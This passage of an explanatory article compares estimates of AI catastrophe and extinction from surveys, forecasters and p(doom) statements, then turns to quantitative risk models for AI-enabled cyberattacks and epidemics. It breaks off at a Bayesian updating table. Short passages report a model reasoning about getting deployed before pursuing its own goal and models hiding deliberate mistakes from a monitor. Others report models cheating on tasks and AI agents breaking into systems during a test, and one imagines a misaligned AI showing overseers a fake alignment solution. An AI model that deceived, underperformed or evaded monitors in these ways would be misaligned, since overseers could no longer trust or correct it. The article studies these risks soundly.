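Much of the gap probably comes from differences in which harms the two surveys count. Five years of fraud or job losses could reach the MIT survey's top level without any event that meets LEAP's criteria. So could a total surveillance state, even if it killed nobody and cost very little. The causes that LEAP's panelists expected also fit its lower threshold for deaths. Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks came first, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A software error in a hospital network could plausibly kill 50 people, but it would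 be very unlikely to kill a million.

Another likely cause is the choice between mean and median. If three-quarters of a panel answered 5% and the rest answered 70%, the mean would be about 21% and the median 5%. The MIT experts disagreed most about catastrophe, so their median may well be lower than their mean.

The list of levels may also have raised the MIT figures. Splitting 100 points equally over five levels puts 20 on catastrophe, close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. An expert who believed the chance was 2% but answered halfway between that and an equal split would report 11%, enough to put a risk over the 10% line. This could help explain why even the least alarming of the 24 risks stayed above 5%.

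The scenarios also account for some of the difference. LEAP's panelists had to allow for governments and companies possibly taking new precautions, while the MIT figure of 21.5% is for a scenario in which they take none. The MIT experts gave 12% for a scenario with pragmatic measures, and LEAP's 15.5% lies between the two MIT figures. This is partly a coincidence, though, because the MIT figures cover only one risk.

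The MIT panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who rated the dangers they worked on. Saeri and colleagues add that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But on LEAP's question the superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the experts did, so a lack of forecasting experience can't fully explain the MIT panel's higher estimates. Nor does the timing of the surveys explain them. LEAP's panelists answered more than six months later, after further progress in AI, which would more naturally have raised their estimates than lowered them.

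Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a weak test, because a forecast of 3% would also be within a factor of ten of 21.5%. The threshold for harm can also change a forecast considerably. In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave an 80% chance to an event that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of damage. That is about five times LEAP's figure for roughly the same deadline, even though the Metaculus question counts only malfunctions and requires twice as many deaths. But its damage threshold is a hundred times lower, so an expensive software failure would meet it.

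## Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

The top level of the MIT survey begins at a million deaths. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which would mean more than 800 million deaths. Extinction would kill everyone, so no recovery would be possible. Estimates of the chance that AI causes something this bad range from less than 0.01% to more than 99%.

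### How much danger faster progress adds

The table repeats the median expert's estimates of the risk of AI-related catastrophe from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, for slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. It also shows the average yearly risk those estimates imply for the period since the previous date.

| By the end of | Slow progress | Per year | Rapid progress | Per year |
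|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.1% |

If progress is slow, the yearly risk more than doubles after 2030, presumably because the experts expect AI to become powerful later. In both scenarios it falls by half or more after 2050. Perhaps they think people will have learned to control AI by then, or will already have suffered the catastrophe. Or perhaps few of them worked out the yearly risk.

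The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, yet the yearly risk after 2050 is five times higher if progress is rapid. The experts may believe that a rushed start would do lasting damage, for example by putting AI in charge of important systems before anyone knows how to make it safe. They may also take rapid progress as a sign that AI is a more powerful technology than it would otherwise seem.

AI accounts for 67% of the century's catastrophic risk if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median estimates are 15% for catastrophe from any cause and 10% for catastrophe from AI, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. With slow progress, the risk from AI is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes. This is rough arithmetic with medians, but it suggests that faster progress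 increases the risk from AI without much changing the other risks.

Some panelists would reject that separation. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own.

They also disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to count as a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. This would help explain why the median expert gives a 62% chance to LEAP's smaller harm event by 2050, but only 2% to a catastrophe.

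### Combining the scenarios

An overall probability is the weighted average of the conditional ones. The summer 2025 figures of 28%, 49% and 23% for slow, moderate and rapid progress can serve as example weights. The institute published no catastrophe estimate for moderate progress, so it is assumed here to lie between those for slow and rapid progress.

| AI progress to 2030 | Weight | Catastrophe by 2100 | Contribution |
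|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 49% | 2% to 10% | 1.0% to 4.9% |
| Rapid | 23% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.8% to 7.8% |

The total of about 4% to 8% is only an illustration, because the weights are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities of the scenarios, and they are a year older than the catastrophe estimates. The calculation also multiplies averages by medians, which can mislead.

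The experts' unconditional answers provide a partial check. They gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, which are near the bottom of the ranges that the same calculation gives, 0.3% to 0.7% and 1.9% to 3.9%. It is more likely that 23% is too high a probability for rapid progress than that the experts consider moderate progress hardly more dangerous than slow progress. If 23% is too high, the true total for 2100 could be below 4%.

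### What earlier surveys found

The forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament debated 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. They considered both catastrophe, which they defined as LEAP does, and extinction. These were the medians for AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts on AI risk | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
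| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups' estimates differed almost sixfold on catastrophe and eightfold on extinction. Dividing the second row by the first gives the rough chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone, 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether anyone would survive one.

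News reports sometimes give only one of the tournament's two extinction estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* presents the experts' figure, "near 3 per cent", as the tournament's estimate. Lohn cites the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The tournament's experts were also more worried in 2022 than LEAP's experts are now, even when LEAP's experts consider a world of rapid progress. This does not mean that experts have become less worried, because many of the tournament's experts studied threats to humanity for a living, while LEAP also includes economists and computer scientists who do not.

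AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers, asking them to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task and to divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction as the anchor for the last. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that 48% of 738 respondents in 2022 gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the share was 38% in 2023. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers, so the fall may reflect who answered more than any change of mind.

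The scale is useful because it makes people consider good and bad outcomes together. Its weakness is that extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so researchers might differ on whether to include a permanent worldwide dictatorship. An older survey, from before 2014, also used the words "bad" and "extremely bad". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the experts' combined probability for those two levels as 31%, which includes outcomes far milder than extinction.

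In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. When the question was limited to the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that 37.8% to 51.4% of researchers, depending on the survey's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

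These answers can't be compared directly with LEAP's, because neither outcome includes the other. An AI that took permanent control without killing anyone would count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP. A war fought with AI weapons that killed a billion people but left the survivors in control would count only for LEAP.

Estimates can depend even more on who answers than on the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a talk at Harvard answered a very similar question. Their average before the talk was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges such as 40–60%.

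In November 2026 Kauk put the extinction question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models, still using the researchers' answers as the human benchmark. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. A chatbot's estimate may therefore repeat the published surveys without showing how much the researchers disagreed.

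### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

P(doom) began as a half-joking shorthand and is now a standard interview question for people who work on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists answers from below 0.01%, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI danger, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. As Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The people in the next table were therefore forecasting different things.

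| Person | Figure | Outcome | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly "messed up our future" | The same |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
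| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | About 20% | Krakovna dies because of AI | Before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 50% | AI wipes out humanity | No time limit |

Christiano gave both figures on the same day, and his 46% for the broader meaning of doom is more than double his 20% for most humans dying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46%. Both figures are conditional on someone building such powerful AI. A person who agreed with the 20% but saw only a 60% chance of anyone building it by 2040 would put the chance that it is built by then and most humans die within the following ten years at 12%.

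Deadlines also change easily when estimates are repeated. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and three paragraphs later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the estimated risk for that period.

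The outcome attached to an estimate can also change when others report it. LEAP's organisers describe Amodei's view as a 25% chance of extinction, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include events that most of humanity would survive.

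Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the risk above 50% in his purely personal view, and at 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others. In August 2026 he repeated the lower range and called all such estimates "a wild guess".

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives a p(doom) of 20%, meaning a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. Alexander assumes that companies will keep working on safety about as hard as they do now. If they did only what ordinary business incentives encourage, the figure would be 50%. Alexander also sees a 30% chance that, if AI doesn't eliminate humanity, something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Adding 30% of the remaining 80% brings the total to 44%.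 Both the narrow and broad figures are almost the same as Christiano's.

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in time. Alexander kept p(doom) at 20% instead of cutting it to 12%, partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger, and delay doesn't lower an estimate that has no deadline. It would lower a forecast for 2100 a great deal, since Alexander thinks a good pause could delay the danger by 20 to 50 years. Alexander admits that attachment to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low may also have played a part.

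The website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a more basic objection, which is that people can have a high p(doom) for different reasons. One person may think disaster is impossible to prevent, while another thinks people could prevent it but won't bother. If the public assumes that a high number always means disaster can't be prevented, such numbers could discourage efforts to prevent it. Giving separate probabilities for different responses would avoid this, much as LEAP's scenarios separate slow from rapid progress.

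A statement without a number is sometimes clearer about the outcome and its rough timing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Readers still have to guess how likely "meaningful" is.

### How hard alignment might be

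Experts' estimates would still differ widely if everyone agreed on the outcome, date and conditions. Many of the differences concern alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks how hard alignment might be by which method would suffice for AI powerful enough to transform the world. It expands on an informal scale by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

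| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, provided nobody gives the AI an obviously bad goal |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback plus feedback from AI that imitates human judgement |
| 4 | Methods that let people and AI together judge work that people can't judge alone |
| 5 | Better versions of those methods, which AI researchers help to invent |
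| 6 | Tools that detect deception in an AI's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous AI that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory that predicts how AI will behave before anyone builds it |
| 9 | A new kind of AI, because nobody can align the present kind |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The scale is ordinal, and the gaps between levels may grow towards the top. It also assumes two sharp breaks. Above level 3, an AI that behaves perfectly in front of human judges has probably learned to deceive them, so good behaviour is no longer evidence of good goals. Above level 7, AI suddenly becomes so much more capable that the old methods stop working, and nobody can safely experiment on it.

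A belief about alignment can be spread over these levels, as *How difficult is AI alignment?*, a 2024 sequel, does with several example curves. Grouping the levels into its easy, medium and hard bands shows how such beliefs turn into a p(doom). Suppose two people agree on how often humanity would fail in each band but disagree about which band it is in:

| Band | Chance of disaster in this band | First person's belief | Second person's belief |
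|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1 to 3) | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| Medium (levels 4 to 7) | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard (levels 8 to 10) | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall chance of disaster | | 17% | 56% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that people can agree about companies and governments and still give estimates that differ more than threefold. The chance is below 100% in the hard band because people might decide not to build such AI, and above zero in the easy band because developers can still be reckless. The scale leaves out deliberate misuse, which would be a larger share of the total danger if alignment turned out to be easy.

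Beliefs about the level of danger also affect which research seems worthwhile. Better training on human feedback would solve the problem at level 2, but at level 6 it might only teach an AI to look trustworthy, which would make the danger harder to see and the product easier to sell. One safety researcher can therefore sincerely consider another's work harmful.

There is still little evidence about the level. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told an OpenAI model to pursue a goal above all else. The model's reasoning was that it should choose the answer that would get it deployed, then pursue the goal. In OpenAI's later test of Astra, a monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, which shows that a model can hide its abilities well. Both results make it less safe to rely on good behaviour alone, as levels 1 to 3 do. But the researchers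 had prompted the behaviour in both cases, so neither shows that ordinary training produces deceptive goals.

### The case for low estimates

People with low estimates can argue that AI may never become powerful enough to take over. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics, but argues that this is different from recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one without human help. Existing systems improve parts of themselves, but towards objectives that people chose. Klainerman compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another.

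The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that the last steps will be easy. It is a weaker reason for confidence, because AI is already speeding up AI research, and an AI that needed some human help could still become very dangerous. The argument also does little to rule out people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

A second argument is that AI will become very powerful, but there will be many chances to prevent disaster. Alexander notes that current language models seem surprisingly friendly and already understand human values well. Companies could also run millions of copies of an AI as capable as the best human researchers to work on alignment. Even a misaligned AI would have a reason to do some of this work properly, since it would want its successor to share its goals. It would then have to solve the problem while showing its overseers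 a fake solution, and good monitoring might catch the deception. Disasters that serve as warnings could also prompt governments to act.

To cause human extinction, AI would also have to kill people in every part of the world and keep its own power stations and factories running afterwards. This is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than the death of one person in ten.

### The case for high estimates

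People with high estimates assume the same powerful AI but doubt that its goals would be compatible with human survival. Of all the goals an AI could have, only a tiny fraction resemble human values. An AI with other goals would have a reason to stop humans from interfering, even if it didn't hate them. Humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction while pursuing their own goals. Several current models cheat on their tasks, which suggests that training does not reliably produce the goals developers want.

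*AGI Ruin* argues that almost all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain death to anything better, and that current methods are not on course to do it. Yudkowsky would gladly accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. In Yudkowsky's view, people who debate the finer points of human values are worrying about the wrong stage. The problem is so hard because engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with an AI that can defeat humanity may leave no chance to try again. If alignment is at level 8 or above, practice on weaker systems would not help much either.

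This argument does not depend on a precise date or method of attack, so it is hard to refute by finding a flaw in one scenario. But it depends heavily on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, developers will see many smaller failures first, and some of what they learn should carry over. The argument also depends heavily on developers pressing ahead, which commercial and military competition makes quite likely, though not certain.

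Each side's estimate also depends on what it treats as the default. If a disaster requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 26%. If survival instead requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 74%. Lohn notes that sceptics in a later study tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. The sceptics' distrust is reasonable, but it should apply equally to long arguments that everything will be fine.

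An estimate above 95% requires near-certainty both that alignment is very hard and that nobody will stop AI development in time. An estimate below 0.01% requires near-certainty that AI will stay too weak to cause such a disaster or that people will keep it under control throughout the forecast period. The evidence about alignment is too thin to support that much confidence in either direction, but reasonable people can still disagree by a factor of ten or more.

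## Calculating risk from a model's measured capabilities

Most of the estimates of catastrophe above come from people who weighed everything they knew at once and stated a number. Engineers who assess reactors and aircraft break an accident into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. Several research groups are trying to do the same for AI, starting from a model's test scores.

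### What reactors have that AI lacks

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, describes how the nuclear power industry came to use probabilities to assess risk. The original argument for safety was that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, so regulators needed probabilities to argue that meltdowns were very unlikely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimates in a 1975 study. Critics attacked the estimates, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of the study's findings. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such faults that same year.

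The method, probabilistic risk assessment, works well when engineers know how often parts fail. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. Regulators can then limit how often a failure may happen. The US limit for damage to a reactor's core is once in 10,000 years of operation. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to 114,155 years of flying.

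AI has no such table of failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can easily divide a modern AI model into parts and test each one, as engineers do with a power grid. Unlike a pump, an AI system may also discover new ways to fail. Records of harm are sparse too, because criminals rarely publish their failed attacks and companies often don't disclose the successful ones.

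### From a test score to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, proposed a method with six steps and developed it on cyberattacks:

1. Choose a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their lists allowed 560 combinations. They modelled nine, favouring attacks that were already common or that they expected AI to make worse.
2. Break the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete several steps.
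3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics and past cases, and have an expert check the results. To test this check, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. Tie each factor to a capability measure, usually a benchmark with tasks that run from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if a particular task were the hardest one AI could reliably solve. Under the IDEA protocol, each gives a best guess and a range for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
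6. Simulate. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of yearly damage.

Once the experts have finished, anyone can look up a new model's risk from its benchmark score.

Suppose criminal gangs email fake invoices to small companies. All the numbers in this example are invented. A gang succeeds if its email reaches the right employee (40%), the employee believes it (10%) and the bank does not stop the payment (50%). Multiplying these probabilities gives each email a 2% chance of success. The experts then judge that AI able to solve a certain benchmark task would let each gang send twice as many emails and make employees twice as likely to believe them.

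| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $4 million | $16 million |

Doubling two of the four factors multiplies the damage by four, and doubling all of them would multiply it by 16. Moderate improvements in every part of a crime can therefore greatly increase the damage.

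The simulation matters because the experts are unsure. Suppose they think AI might leave the number of attempts unchanged, double it or quadruple it, with equal chances, and think the same about the chance of success. There are nine equally likely combinations:

| Expected yearly damage | $4 million | $8 million | $16 million | $32 million | $64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations out of nine | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

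The average is about $22 million, well above the $16 million you get from multiplying the middle guesses. The figure has a one-in-three chance of being $32 million or more. A real model has too many combinations to list, so the computer samples them.

For a rare disaster, the same factors give a probability. If ten groups each try once a year with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 1%. If AI doubles both the number of groups and each group's chance of success, the yearly chance of at least one success rises to nearly 4%.

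### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine attack scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of them. AI that could solve every task on the two benchmarks used in the paper would increase it much further. The estimates were less certain for more capable AI, because the experts had seen what existing systems could do but had to guess about better ones.

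Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give as many as 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of capability. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five imaginary experts.

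In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. In two scenarios, AI seemed to *reduce* the damage. The simulated experts' explanation was that clumsy AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but their ranges were also narrower than those of the original estimates, which lowered the average for no good reason.

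The comparisons between steps may be more useful than the totals. Without AI, the ransomware gangs were more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights on a computer than at moving from one computer to the next. With the AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving between computers. A company deciding which defence to pay for could use that result even if the dollar figures were far off.

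### Bands and a report card

Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision in return for wider coverage. An assessor goes through an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect, and imagines how each could lead to harm. The assessor then rates each scenario on six levels of severity and nine levels of likelihood. The highest likelihood band covers probabilities from one in ten to one in two, and the lowest covers those below one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

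| | Murray and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A few scenarios in detail | A broad search for scenarios |
| Likelihood | A range for each factor | One of nine bands |
| Harm | Dollars per year, for cyberattacks | One of six bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic |
| Main result | A distribution of yearly damage | A report card of risk levels |

Probability bands are useful when the estimates behind them are rough. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that a capability exists, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it and a 1% chance that the misuse causes harm. The chance of the whole scenario is then one in 2,000. Nobody could defend that exact figure, but it is easier to defend saying that the chance is closer to one in a thousand than one in a million.

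The report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of characteristics, and the highest overall. This keeps one severe danger from being lost in an average, but it hides how many dangers there are. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of causing the same disaster, its total chance is almost 10%, yet the overall risk level would be the same as for one scenario. A careful reader could notice the difference in a separate table that counts the scenarios at each level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", a mistake that a single overall rating makes easy.

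### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

A simpler approach is to describe a capability and ask experts what the overall risk would be if AI had it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

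| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

If the yearly risk stayed constant, a risk of 0.3% a year would mean a 3% chance of such an epidemic in ten years, and 1.5% a year would mean 14%. The safeguards were protections against tricks that make a model give forbidden help, and a legal requirement that DNA manufacturers screen their customers and orders. Together they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. The estimate assumes that governments and companies adopt both measures and that the measures work.

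The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the problem-solving test by April 2025. Most participants had expected this only after 2030.

Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a 1.5% risk for 2028. An unconditional estimate averages the conditional ones, so their unconditional 0.3% is consistent with their conditional 1.5% only if they gave AI at most about a 20% chance of reaching that score by early 2026, the question's date. They were wrong about the timing, and correcting the mistake should have raised their estimate fivefold.

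Later forecasters did not make that jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts after o3 had matched the virologists. The respondents' median probability for a very similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different forecasters, which may explain some of the gap. Forecasters probably also find a test score more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has achieved it and no epidemic has followed.

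### Experts still supply the key numbers

Nobody has measured how much a given benchmark score raises a criminal's chance of success, so the experts have to guess, and some guess carelessly. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

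Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data are scarce. They add that experts can see exactly where they disagree when they give precise numbers. Critics have much less to correct when a developer sets its threshold at "meaningful" help with an attack.

In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, Fabien argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI model to the experts and ask them directly for the total damage. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. The formula also treats the factors as independent. In the invoice example, doubling the chance of success would make the crime more profitable and might attract twice as many gangs, in which case the damage would rise eightfold instead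 of fourfold. Banks might then improve their checks and halve the success rate, which would bring the increase back to fourfold.

The modellers answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining quite different attacks. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question up gave better estimates. They said they did not know whether multiplying the answers together cancels out this advantage, and would like to try both approaches. Fabien's argument seems stronger for estimating the total, because an expert can allow for reactions that the formula leaves out. The formula is better for finding which step of an attack AI helps most, which defenders need to know.

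*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combined a model with a survey to study worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. It modeled attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage separately, and surveyed experts and forecasters about the overall risk. When respondents were told to assume that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite attack programs, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

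### Causes the model leaves out

Risk models often include a "leak" term, an allowance for causes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so a route to harm missing from the diagram adds nothing to the calculated risk. Suppose the invoice gangs could also telephone employees with a cloned voice, with an independent 3% chance of success. A gang that tried both would succeed almost 5% of the time, but the estimate from a model that included only email would still be 2%.

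Entirely new crimes are harder to model because if nobody commits a crime today, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase leaves zero. The modellers reply that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Experts had suggested to them that an AI agent might be the attacker. Within about eight months, AI agents taking an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The modellers could still be right that new kinds of attack account for a small share of the total damage, but all nine of their scenarios have human attackers.

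Rare, enormous losses are also easy to miss. If one successful invoice fraud in 1,000 cost $100 million, the average damage per success would rise from $20,000 to about $120,000, but an expert picturing a typical case would not think of the $100 million fraud. Murray and colleagues agree that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

Some omissions make the estimates too high. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. If safeguards kept three-quarters of the gangs from using AI, the expected damage in the invoice example would be $7 million instead of $16 million.

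### Whether tests reflect use

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, warns that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm the model does. The same doubt applies to tests of dangerous knowledge.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Parry and colleagues describe. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five, which is too few to rule out an effect. Still, the trial shows that a model can do very well on an expert's test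 without helping beginners nearly as much as forecasters expected, though newer models may help more.

Trials like this could replace benchmarks as the starting point for the calculation. Parry and colleagues asked what the yearly risk of a major outbreak would be if a later trial had different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold rise in laboratory success raised the estimated risk only about fourfold, presumably because an outbreak requires much more than laboratory skill, including someone who wants to cause one or makes a serious mistake.

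Murray and colleagues also consider trials better evidence, but say they are expensive, go out of date when a new model appears and can't measure AI that does not exist yet. Benchmarks are cheap, and experts can use them to think about future AI by imagining a model that solves every task. The modellers hope to publish predictions of future trials in advance so that others can check them. They had not yet compared their cyber models with real incidents, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

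## How estimates change as evidence arrives

In a risk model tied to a benchmark, a new test score changes the estimate automatically. Experts who give an overall estimate have to decide how much new evidence should matter. They can do this consistently by using Bayes' theorem. They multiply the probability of each danger level by the chance of seeing the evidence if that level is the true one, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

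### Updating over levels

Suppose a forecaster gives LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 28%, 49% and 23%. (The panel's figures were predicted vote shares, used here as probabilities only for illustration.) The forecaster thinks a research breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening soon if progress is slow, 10% if it is moderate and 40% if it is rapid.

| Scenario | Before | Chance of a breakthrough | Product | After a breakthrough | After no breakthrough |
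|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28% | 2% | 0.56% | 4% | 32% |
| Moderate | 49% | 10% | 4.9% | 33% | 52% |
| Rapid | 23% | 40% | 9.2% | 63% | 16% |
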